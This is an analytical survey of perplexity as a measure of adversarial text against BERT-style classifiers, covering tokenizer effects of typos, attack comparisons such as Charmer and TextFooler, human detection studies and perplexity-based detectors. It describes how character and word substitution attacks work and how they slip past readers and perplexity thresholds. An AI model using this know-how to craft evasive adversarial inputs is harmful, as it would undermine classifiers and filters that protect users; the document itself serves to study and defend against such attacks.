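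Splitting a string into more tokens lowers its probability even when the spelling is correct. Lesci and colleagues trained language models and compared strings that barely made it into the tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that barely missed it. The two groups are otherwise similar, so a jump in probability at the cutoff should come from the tokenizer. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings split in two had −10.60, a loss of 2.88 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters, the loss was around 1 nat. The models had often seen these ordinary strings split into the same two tokens. Misspellings are much rarer, so splitting them should lower the probability more.

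Tao and colleagues also compared each model's predictions for the next token after a clean text and after a corrupted one. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for completely different ones. Averaged over a panel of models, the divergence was 0.30 when 10% of the characters were wrong and 0.17 when 10% of the words were missing.

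### Easy pieces and a larger denominator

When a misspelling splits a word into more tokens, the extra tokens can partly offset the rise in perplexity, especially when the last piece is easy to predict from the earlier ones. The next table shows this for "disppointed" in a 20-token sentence. The surprisals and the split into three pieces are invented for illustration.

| | Surprisal, original | Surprisal, misspelled |
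|---|---|---|
| "disappointed", or "dis" | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| "pp" | | 8.0 |
| "ointed" | | 0.5 |
| Next word, "after" | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The other 18 tokens | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Total | 100.0 | 112.5 |
| Number of tokens | 20 | 22 |
| Average | 5.00 | 5.11 |
| Perplexity | 148 | 166 |

The misspelling adds 12.5 nats of surprisal, making the sentence about 270,000 times less probable, but it raises perplexity by only 12%. A single-token substitute that added the same 12.5 nats would raise perplexity by 87%, to 277. Much of the difference comes from the token "ointed", whose surprisal is far below the sentence's average and so lowers that average.

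Averaging over characters instead of tokens removes most of this distortion. If the sentence above has 100 characters, the misspelling raises its perplexity per character by 15%, and a substitute word as long as the original raises it by 13%.

### The cost of one extra letter

Character edits nevertheless raise perplexity per token a great deal in practice. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, scored three short sentences with GPT-2:

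| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

They use the example to warn against relying on perplexity to test whether readers would notice an attack, because the second sentence reverses the meaning and the third keeps it.

The perplexities also show roughly how much surprisal the extra letter added. GPT-2's tokenizer most likely splits "goodd" into "good" and "d". If the script skipped the first token, as the standard code does, the first sentence has three scored tokens and a total surprisal of 3 × ln 136.60, or 14.8 nats. The second sentence has 16.4 nats. The third has four scored tokens and 27.8 nats. Replacing "good" with "bad" therefore added 1.7 nats, while the extra letter added 13.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 470,000. Here the first piece of the misspelled word is "good"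 itself, so it adds no surprisal, and the whole increase comes from the "d".

The sentence is so short that this one letter multiplies its perplexity by 7.7. In a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 148, adding the same 13.1 nats would raise perplexity by 47%.

### Perplexity by attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack, Charmer, inserts, replaces or deletes one character at a time. It first tries a space at every position in the text and keeps the 20 positions where this hurts the classifier most. It then tries deletion and every character that occurs in the dataset at each of those positions, and makes the one change that hurts the classifier most. It repeats these steps until the label changes or it reaches 10 edits, or 20 for news stories. Against BERT, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of the texts in five datasets. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, considers only one position per step.

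The next table gives the mean GPT-2 perplexity of the attacked texts, with BERT as the victim model. It includes three attacks not yet described. TextGrad uses the classifier's gradients to replace words and, like GBDA, penalises high perplexity. CWBA also uses gradients but changes characters. An attack by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton repeatedly makes the most harmful typo it can find. In MNLI, QNLI and RTE, which consist of sentence pairs, the attacks changed only one sentence of each pair.

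| Attack | Type | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | RTE | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Word | 296 | 124 | 715 | 747 | 193 |
| BAE | Word | 351 | 60 | 360 | 259 | 78 |
| BERT-Attack | Word | 347 | 102 | 290 | 443 | 118 |
| TextFooler | Word | 539 | 211 | 577 | 972 | 334 |
| TextGrad | Word | 335 | 182 | 360 | 532 | 298 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 700 | 257 | 989 | 556 | 483 |
| TextBugger | Character | 397 | 201 | 666 | 439 | 225 |
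| CWBA | Character | 1,207 | – | – | – | 758 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Character | 610 | 120 | 741 | 487 | 278 |
| Charmer | Character | 569 | 154 | 999 | 987 | 161 |
| Charmer-Fast | Character | 645 | 191 | 1,158 | 972 | 220 |

The study's results table has no row for the original texts, so its figures can be used to rank the attacks but not to measure how much any of them raised perplexity. The ranking is also uncertain, because the attacks succeeded on different shares of the texts. On AG-News, a set of news stories, BAE succeeded on 17% and Charmer on 98.5%. BAE's perplexity there may be low partly because it succeeded only on the easiest stories.

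On SST-2, the five word-level attacks had mean perplexities between 296 and 539. Every character-level attack except TextBugger, which also substitutes whole words, had a higher mean. On the same dataset, Ge and colleagues found a higher mean for TextBugger than for DeepWordBug, the reverse of the order here. Neither order is very reliable, because these means depend heavily on a few extreme sentences and the success rates differ.

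CWBA's high perplexity probably comes from the characters it uses. In one news story, it replaced the "t" in "after" with an Armenian letter. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with an ordinary tokenizer and replaced characters in English passages with foreign and look-alike ones. Replacing 10% of the characters raised the model's perplexity from 269 to 18,581. The same change raised the perplexity of a similar model that receives each word as a picture from 139 to only 185. Both models were very small, so the exact figures mean little for GPT-2, but they suggest that the increase comes mainly from the tokens and not from how the word looks.

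### Where character attacks score lower

Charmer's adversarial text has higher perplexity than TextFooler's on three datasets and lower perplexity on the other two. The next table lists these perplexities and the average number of characters each attack inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Dataset | Characters changed, Charmer | Characters changed, TextFooler | Perplexity, Charmer | Perplexity, TextFooler |
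|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 3.7 | 53.2 | 161 | 334 |
| QNLI | 1.9 | 23.4 | 154 | 211 |
| SST-2 | 1.5 | 17.2 | 569 | 539 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 9.8 | 999 | 577 |
| RTE | 1.6 | 7.4 | 987 | 972 |

Charmer does best against TextFooler where TextFooler has to change the most text. The CLARE study allows a rough check on AG-News. It measured a perplexity of 331 for TextFooler on news stories, almost the same as the 334 here, so its figure of 62.8 for the original stories is probably a fair baseline. From that baseline, TextFooler raised log perplexity by 1.67. In the CLARE study it changed 23% of the words, or about ten in a typical story, which is 0.17 per word. Charmer raised log perplexity by 0.94 with 3.7 edits, or about 0.26 per edit. By this estimate, one Charmer edit raises log perplexity more than one substituted word does, but Charmer makes far fewer changes.

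Perplexity also depends on the kind of edit. In every dataset, Charmer most often inserted punctuation and symbols, such as brackets, full stops, commas and dollar signs. GPT-2's tokenizer almost always keeps letters and punctuation in separate tokens, so a comma after a word adds one token and leaves the word whole. A symbol inside a word still splits it, as when Charmer changed "force" to "for$ce" in a QNLI sentence. News stories already contain many brackets, dashes and stray codes, so an extra symbol is probably less surprising there than in a film review.

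This doesn't explain all of the differences. On SST-2, Charmer also changed less than a tenth as many characters as TextFooler, but its text still had slightly higher perplexity. SST-2 sentences are short, so one broken word has a large effect on the average.

### A smaller mean rise but a larger effect size

In Ge and colleagues' tests against BERT on SST-2, DeepWordBug raised mean perplexity less than the genetic attack did but had a larger effect size (1.62 against 1.33). This is because the genetic attack's results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2,212 compared with 599 for DeepWordBug. A few extremely odd sentences account for much of the genetic attack's mean, but they affect its effect size much less because that measure uses logarithms.

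On the logarithmic scale, the medians estimated earlier imply an average perplexity gap of about 1.50 for DeepWordBug and 0.91 for the genetic attack. Dividing each by its effect size gives standard deviations of 0.93 and 0.69 for the gaps. So DeepWordBug's gaps probably vary somewhat more, and its larger effect size comes from a larger average gap.

The standard deviation of perplexity for DeepWordBug was between 572 and 599 against all three victim models, about the same as for the original sentences, while the other four attacks ranged from 1,475 to 9,998. The extra tokens that misspellings add are a likely explanation. Suppose a misspelling adds 12.5 nats and two tokens to a 20-token sentence. A perplexity of 50 would rise by 24%, but a perplexity of 3,000 would fall by 15%, because 12.5 nats is less than the surprisal of two average tokens in that sentence. Misspellings therefore raise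 the perplexity of predictable sentences most and change that of the oddest ones little. Whole-word substitutes add fewer tokens, so they can greatly raise the perplexity of a sentence that is already odd.

### Stronger scoring models

These measurements of attacks all use GPT-2, a model from 2019. A better model might assign a typo such as "disppointed" a higher probability, but its surprisal can only fall so far. Suppose writers misspell one word in 1,000, and a given word has 100 equally likely misspellings. Any particular misspelling then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, given the intended word, so its surprisal would be ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, even under a perfect model. GPT-2's 13.1 nats for "goodd" is not far above that. A perfect model would also predict the correct word better, so the typo could stand out more against the rest of the text.

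A stronger model could better predict the words after a misspelling, because it could work out what the writer meant and continue as if the word were correct. Tao and colleagues' results for 18 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, give little sign that size alone achieves this. With 10% of the characters wrong, the divergence in next-token predictions was 0.334 for the largest GPT-2 and 0.362 for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 0.306 at 3 billion parameters to 0.363 at 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the lowest divergence, 0.241. Divergence measures how much the predictions change, which is different from how wrong they become. Corrupting 10% of the characters also damages around four in ten five-letter words, far more than most attacks do.

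Results on tasks are more favourable to large models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a 10% typo rate cut the performance of small versions of Google's Gemma by 9.9% and of large ones by 3.7%. Models of every size lost some performance. But a model can answer a question correctly despite a typo and still assign the typo a very low probability, so these results don't show that the perplexity penalty shrinks with model size.

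Lesci and colleagues' splitting loss is closer to perplexity. It dropped from 2.88 nats to about 1 as models grew, but it barely fell between 340 million and 850 million parameters, and it concerns correctly spelled strings.

The tokenizer and the training data may matter more than model size. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while tokenizers with smaller units split the text more consistently. Tao and colleagues continued training several models on text with deliberate errors, and the average divergence after character errors fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

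None of these studies scores the same misspelled texts with both GPT-2 and a much stronger model, which would be the direct test. On the evidence available, a stronger model would probably reduce the surprisal added by splitting and some of the effect on later words, but a typo would still add around ten nats or more.

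## Perplexity, fluency and what human readers notice

Adversarial text often has to get past human readers as well as a classifier. Researchers who attack classifiers commonly use perplexity in place of human judgment and call it fluency. For example, *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) equates fluency with GPT-2 perplexity and treats grammatical errors, similarity to human writing and validity separately. This substitution works only if people object to the same texts to which a language model assigns low probability.

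### Five properties of a text

| Property | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A language model gives the text's words high probability | Perplexity |
| Grammaticality | The text follows the rules of the language | A grammar checker, or a question to readers |
| Fluency | The text reads smoothly | Readers' ratings, or perplexity as a substitute |
| Naturalness | Readers don't suspect that a program altered the text | The share of readers who do suspect it |
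| Validity | Readers still give the text the original's correct label | The share of readers' labels that match |

The linguist Noam Chomsky separated predictability from grammaticality in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Hardly anyone would have said it before then, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, adds that grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly. Speakers can instead report acceptability, which is a matter of degree and means how good a sentence sounds to them. Acceptability is close to what the table calls fluency.

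### Correct but improbable sentences

Names and technical terms raise perplexity without making a sentence worse. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the example of "Cordelia went to the store", which should be less probable than "He went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia. GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people rarely write about several moons.

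Their explanation is that a sentence's probability depends on the message and on any errors in expressing it. Suppose each message m has one correct wording, a writer makes an error with a small probability ε, and each error can take K forms. A version of the sentence with d errors then has a probability of about

(1 − ε) × (ε/K)^d × P(m).

Each error adds ln(K/ε) nats of surprisal, whatever the message. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, that is 6.9 nats. An attack that changes the message from m to m' and introduces d errors therefore adds

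[ln P(m) − ln P(m')] + d × ln(K/ε).

A reader checking the grammar responds only to the second term. The first is large when the new message is unusual, even if the sentence has no errors. It can be close to zero when the new message is the opposite of the old one, because praise and complaints are both common in reviews. The perplexity gap combines the two terms, so it can't show which one an attack has changed.

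Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assign to correct and incorrect sentences. When a correct sentence and an incorrect one expressed nearly the same message, the models gave the correct one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate correct from incorrect by probability, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after several corrections for length and word frequency. An adversarial text and its original fall between these two cases because they share most of their words but not always their message.

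### Typos, repetition and reversed meaning

Misspellings are the opposite case, real errors that readers notice but forgive. In the "goodd" example, adding one letter raised a sentence's perplexity far more than reversing its meaning did. People make typos too, so a typo is weak evidence that a program altered the text.

Repetition lowers perplexity while making the text worse. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, repeated the last few tokens of each, and scored the results with GPT-2 Large.

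| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last one | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| Last one | 3 | 88 | 25% |
| Last ten | 1 | 36 | 2% |
| Last ten | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

GPT-2 soon gives each new copy a very high probability, so further copies add tokens but almost no surprisal. The perplexity of an 87-token passage would fall from 60 to 5.6 if 120 repeated tokens added no surprisal. The means can be misleading. In the row for one extra copy of the last token, the mean fell by almost half even though perplexity rose in 70% of the passages, so drops in a minority of very high values must account for the fall.

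An adversarial change can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving it fluent and predictable. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that an attack on a sentiment classifier would be trivial if it could replace "amazing" with "awful", since both the classifier and any reader would change their label. Measures of fluency cannot catch this because the new sentence is still fluent.

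### The dispute over perplexity as a measure of quality

Wang and colleagues conclude that perplexity is unreliable for judging text quality. Besides the problem of repetition, they object that perplexity depends on length and punctuation. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately but 61 when joined. Removing only the final punctuation mark, which few readers would mind, raised the mean perplexity of the passages from 169 to 280.

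Their length test assumes that all the passages are equally good, which is doubtful for the shortest ones. They kept anything of three words or more, and the dataset stores headings as separate lines, so some of the "sentences" with very high perplexity are probably headings. Length and repetition also matter less when one model scores the same text before and after a small edit. But the punctuation result applies to attacks, since Charmer, the character-level attack described earlier, mostly inserts punctuation and symbols.

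People's ratings of generated text give further reason to doubt that low perplexity means good writing. The method in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), which makes a language model's output less toxic, produced text with 109% higher perplexity than a rival method's, yet human raters judged it at least comparably fluent. Lappin reports a comparison of stories that people and five models wrote about the same film clips. Measured with the model Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6 and the models' stories 3.1 to 4.3, but the human stories scored higher on a combined measure of coherence. Low perplexity there seems to reflect similarity to a language model's typical output more than good writing.

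Researchers continue to use perplexity because it is easy to compute and needs no human raters. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) acknowledges the limitations of perplexity but still treats it as a useful indication of quality. This is reasonable when a method changes perplexity by a large factor and the texts differ little in other ways.

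### Corrections for length and word frequency

Research on acceptability offers ways to bring probability closer to human judgment. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, compare "the cat is big" with "the yak is big". Speakers should find both equally acceptable, but the second is less probable because "yak" is rare. One widely used correction is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

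SLOR(x) = [ln P(x) − ln P_u(x)] / N.

P_u(x) is the probability of the text if each word's probability were just its overall frequency, and N is the number of tokens. Another correction, PenLP, does not adjust for word frequency and divides ln P(x) by ((5 + N)/6)^0.8. This divisor grows more slowly than N, so long sentences still tend to score lower than short ones.

When a single-token substitute adds surprisal to an adversarial text, SLOR removes the part due to the word's rarity and keeps the part due to its poor fit with the context. By the earlier estimate for PWWS on IMDB, this would remove more than half of the increase.

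Lau and colleagues tested language model scores on 250 sentences. Fifty came from Wikipedia, and the rest were made by machine-translating those into another language and back, which introduced a range of flaws. Annotators rated each sentence from 1 (bad) to 4 (good). According to Lappin, the best models, BERT and XLNet, reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with the mean ratings using the PenLP score. The correlation between one annotator and the average of the others was about 0.75, so the models did nearly as well as a single person. However, both models predict a word from the words on both sides of it, so their scores are not perplexities in the ordinary sense.

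Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found that SLOR corrects too much. They fitted a more flexible score, MORCELA, to people's ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal:

MORCELA(x) = [ln P(x) − β ln P_u(x) + γ] / N.

SLOR is MORCELA with β = 1 and γ = 0. The fitted β was below 1 for every model and smaller for models that matched human ratings better, mostly the larger ones. Those models predict rare words more accurately from context, so they need less correction. With the two largest models in one family, MORCELA's correlation with human ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. Based on the published figures, the correlations were roughly 0.66 for MORCELA and 0.49 for SLOR, compared with 0.86 between two halves of the human raters.

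A newer scoring model isn't necessarily better for computing perplexity. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical knowledge with common and rare words, found that training a language model to be an assistant makes its raw probabilities a less direct guide to acceptability. They may instead reflect the assistant's preferred style of dialogue, so a base model, which hasn't had this training, is the safer choice.

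### What 378 readers noticed

Readers in Zang and colleagues' study rated the attacked sentences only slightly less natural than the originals. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger test in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* and found a substantial difference. They applied nine word-level attacks to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment in IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. From 25,283 successful adversarial texts, they selected about 3,000 of at most 50 words, spread across modification rates of up to 40%.

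The 378 participants included 136 native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 with professional proficiency and 59 with limited proficiency. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants saw five adversarial and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and the clarity of meaning, and decided whether a person had written the text or a program had altered it. If they suspected a program, they marked the altered words.
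2. They saw four more adversarial texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and marked that many.
3. They saw those four texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes had introduced grammar errors and kept the meaning.

Participants suspected 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. They correctly labeled 71.9% of the adversarial texts and 88.8% of the originals. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The table gives the results by attack, with clarity and preserved meaning rated from 1 to 4. "Fast genetic" and "improved genetic" are later versions of the genetic attack, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author.

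| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Clarity | Meaning preserved | Grammar errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| Fast genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| Improved genetic | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 | 43.9% |
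| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 | 50.5% |

BAE and CLARE have the lowest validity, barely better than guessing between two labels, although both use a language model to pick words that fit the context. Their texts also had the fewest added grammar errors. These attacks often flip a text's meaning because the model proposes words that suit the sentence, whether or not they preserve its meaning, and the attack then favours those that change the classifier's prediction. In a review, a word that reverses the opinion is very effective at changing that prediction.

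Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues were most suspicious of the particle swarm attack (68.5%), although its texts had the lowest perplexity of the three attacks that Zang and colleagues compared. Much of that advantage came from changing fewer words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues removed it by sampling texts evenly across modification rates. Participants could then see more clearly how loosely the attack's HowNet substitutes match the original words. The fast genetic attack drew the least suspicion (46.5%), but it never changes more than 20% of the words, while most of the others changed up to 40%. Suspicion rose with the modification rate, so this cap probably helped. Validity did not depend on the modification rate, which suggests that one badly chosen word can be enough to reverse the meaning of a short review.

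Participants found 45.3% of the altered words in texts they suspected, and 52.4% when they knew how many to look for. Participants with professional proficiency recognised more adversarial texts (64.6%) than native speakers or people with limited proficiency, who recognised between 54% and 58%.

### Unclear meaning and grammar errors

Participants suspected adversarial texts less often when they found the meaning clearer. They suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" (1), 75.7% of those rated 2, 56.7% of those rated 3, and 25.5% of those rated "very clear" (4). The rate for "very clear" texts was only slightly above the 21.4% for original texts.

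Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors do not explain suspicion. They report that participants suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. This surprising result may come from a mix-up in the coding of the answers. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" means that the reader found no errors. If the published "yes" and "no" columns are answers to that question, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect.

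Reading "yes" as "grammatical" would also explain two other odd results in the study. First, the attacks whose texts supposedly contained the most errors when participants saw them alone had the fewest added errors when participants compared them with the originals. CLARE ranked first of nine for errors in texts seen alone and last for added errors, and the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.80. Second, participants seemed to report fewer errors as attacks changed more words, while an automatic grammar checker found more. Unclear meaning is still a strong predictor of suspicion, but the claim that grammar errors don't matter is probably wrong.

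LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, whereas participants who compared the adversarial texts with their originals said that 40.6% contained added errors. Some participants may have counted odd word choices as grammar errors, and a rule-based checker would usually miss these.

The participants knew that some texts were altered, and half the texts in the first part were, so people reading ordinary reviews would probably suspect fewer. The study also covers only short English texts about sentiment, and a few odd words are easier to miss in a long technical document than in a 20-word review. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on scientific papers that a language model was reviewing, and human evaluators had trouble finding the paragraph with synonym substitutions, even after learning that the paper had been altered.

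### Attacks under limits set by human judgment

Since readers reject so many adversarial texts, it matters how often an attack can succeed with texts they would accept. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four kinds of constraint on an attack. The edited text should keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original's characters and arouse no suspicion. Which constraints matter depends on the situation. For example, people who download a pirated document don't care that someone altered it to get past a filter.

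They first checked two existing attacks. Judges rated whether the edits kept the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The edits increased the number of errors LanguageTool found in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges who saw a mix of real and TextFooler-edited film reviews told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues imply an accuracy of about 69% for all nine attacks together.

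Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. It keeps the same search but accepts a substitute only if three conditions hold:

- The embeddings of the old and new words have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (1 means that they point in the same direction). TextFooler's own limit is 0.5.
- The embeddings of the whole original and edited sentences have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
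- LanguageTool finds no new grammar errors.

The researchers chose the two similarity thresholds through studies with human judges. The table shows the results against BERT.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
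| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Judges' accuracy in spotting edited reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, so even the strict version was still slightly distinguishable from real text.

When the constraints were removed one at a time, removing the limit on word similarity had the largest effect, bringing the success rate on MR back up from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. An attack restricted to close synonyms leaves few ungrammatical substitutes for the checker to remove. Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on words that differ noticeably in meaning from the originals. A limit on perplexity alone would not exclude those words, as the low validity of BAE and CLARE shows.

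TFAdjusted may be too strict for some purposes. A spammer needs to preserve only the offer, and a review can keep its label when a synonym is loose. The figures measure how often attacks succeed under a stricter standard of meaning than validity requires.

### Perplexity against human ratings

No study seems to have correlated perplexity with human ratings of individual adversarial texts. The closest study, by Xu and colleagues, measured how much an attack lowers a sentence's PenLP score under XLNet. They had first tried a BERT model trained to judge acceptability, but it rated sentences close to word salad as very acceptable.

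One study compared PenLP, an automatic fluency score, with human ratings for three attacks on a sentiment classifier, TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients to choose word replacements, while TYC moves words' embeddings and then looks for the nearest real words. The study tested each attack at a weak and a strong setting, with 50 texts per setting, and asked crowd workers how natural the texts read. PenLP and the workers' ratings put the attacks in broadly the same order. With the strong setting on short Yelp reviews, TextFooler lowered the PenLP score by 2.9 and TYC by 20.7, and the workers also found TYC's texts much less fluent.

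The agreement concerns averages over a handful of attacks, and the gap between TextFooler and TYC is so wide that almost any measure would show it. The human ratings and the automatic score disagreed on smaller differences. The workers rated TextFooler's strongest texts as slightly more fluent than the originals, while the automatic score rated them as worse. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes an attack that has a language model generate the whole text, also reports both perplexity and human ratings of naturalness. Its attack does well on both, but these results again compare methods, not individual texts.

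The missing test would be fairly easy to run, because Dyrmishi and colleagues published their adversarial texts with the participants' answers. A researcher could score each text with GPT-2 and compare the perplexity gap with suspicion, clarity and validity. The evidence above suggests the gap would correlate moderately with suspicion and clarity, especially for heavily edited texts, and weakly with validity. The result would depend on whether the researcher controls for the modification rate, since changing more words raises both perplexity and suspicion.

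## Detecting and repairing adversarial text with perplexity

Readers overlook many adversarial texts, so an automatic detector would be useful, and perplexity is an obvious basis for one. The simplest version measures the perplexity of each incoming text with a scoring model and flags texts above a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks and no access to the classifier it protects.

A lower threshold catches more adversarial texts but also flags more originals. The false-positive rate is the share of original texts that the detector flags. Researchers often fix this rate in advance, say at 5%, and set the threshold to match it on a sample of ordinary text. The AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, is the probability that a random adversarial text scores higher than a random original. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a value below 0.5 means that adversarial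 texts tend to score lower than originals.

### The missing original

For the genetic attack on BERT, Ge and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.33 on SST-2 and 1.56 on IMDB. These are almost certainly paired effect sizes, so they may overstate how well perplexity would work for a detector, which never sees the original. A film-review sentence with a perplexity of 360 might be an edited version of one that scored 144, or an ordinary sentence with an unusual name.

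Ge and colleagues did not publish an unpaired comparison, but we can estimate one using the same assumption that gave the estimated medians, that log perplexity follows a bell curve. A group's average log perplexity is then the logarithm of its median, and the standard deviation of its log perplexity is σ = √ln(1 + (SD/mean)²).

| | SST-2, original | SST-2, adversarial | IMDB, original | IMDB, adversarial |
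|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity (SD) | 316 (616) | 927 (2,212) | 87 (43) | 163 (97) |
| Average log perplexity | 4.97 | 5.88 | 4.36 | 4.94 |
| σ of log perplexity | 1.25 | 1.38 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

On SST-2, the averages differ by 0.91. The typical spread within the two groups is √((1.25² + 1.38²)/2) = 1.32, so the unpaired effect size is 0.91/1.32 = 0.69, about half the paired one. On IMDB, the unpaired effect size is 0.58/0.51 = 1.14. For an unpaired effect size d, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The AUC is therefore 0.69 on SST-2 and 0.79 on IMDB.

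If the detector is allowed to flag 5% of the original texts, its threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above their average perplexity, at about 1,130 on SST-2 and 168 on IMDB. Only 20% of the adversarial sentences on SST-2 and 37% of the adversarial reviews on IMDB exceed the threshold. If the original and adversarial texts had the same standard deviation, the shares would be 17% and 31%.

Pairing each text with its attacked version makes the effect look larger because it cancels the large differences between texts. On SST-2, the change in a sentence's log perplexity has a standard deviation of about 0.69, compared with 1.25 to 1.38 for log perplexity across sentences. Unpredictable sentences tend to stay unpredictable after the attack, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.87 between a sentence's log perplexity before and after. Similarly, the attacked documents in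 *Someone Hid It* rose in perplexity without standing out from their collection.

### Short sentences and long reviews

The genetic attack raises the log perplexity of IMDB reviews less than that of SST-2 sentences (0.58 against 0.91), yet the reviews are easier to detect because their originals vary much less. A text's log perplexity is the average surprisal of its tokens. If surprisals were independent, the standard deviation of that average would shrink with the square root of the text's length. Ge and colleagues' reviews average 162 words and their sentences 18, so the reviews should vary about a third as much, with a predicted σ of 0.42, close to the estimated 0.47. Dependence between tokens and differences in reviewers' styles may account for the remaining gap.

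The same calculation gives these estimates for all five attacks on BERT. "Caught" is the share of adversarial texts with perplexity above the threshold that flags 5% of original texts.

| Attack | AUC, SST-2 | Caught, SST-2 | AUC, IMDB | Caught, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.81 | 28% | 0.81 | 51% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.87 | 23% | 0.76 | 27% |
| Genetic | 0.69 | 20% | 0.79 | 37% |
| PWWS | 0.62 | 16% | 0.78 | 36% |
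| Particle swarm | 0.64 | 17% | 0.64 | 16% |

DeepWordBug is harder to detect on IMDB than on SST-2, even though IMDB texts are longer, because its misspellings raise the log perplexity of a review by only 0.44, compared with 1.50 for a sentence. A high AUC can also be misleading. DeepWordBug has the highest AUC on SST-2, but the detector catches only 23% of its sentences because their perplexities cluster around 700, which is above most originals but below the threshold of about 1,110.

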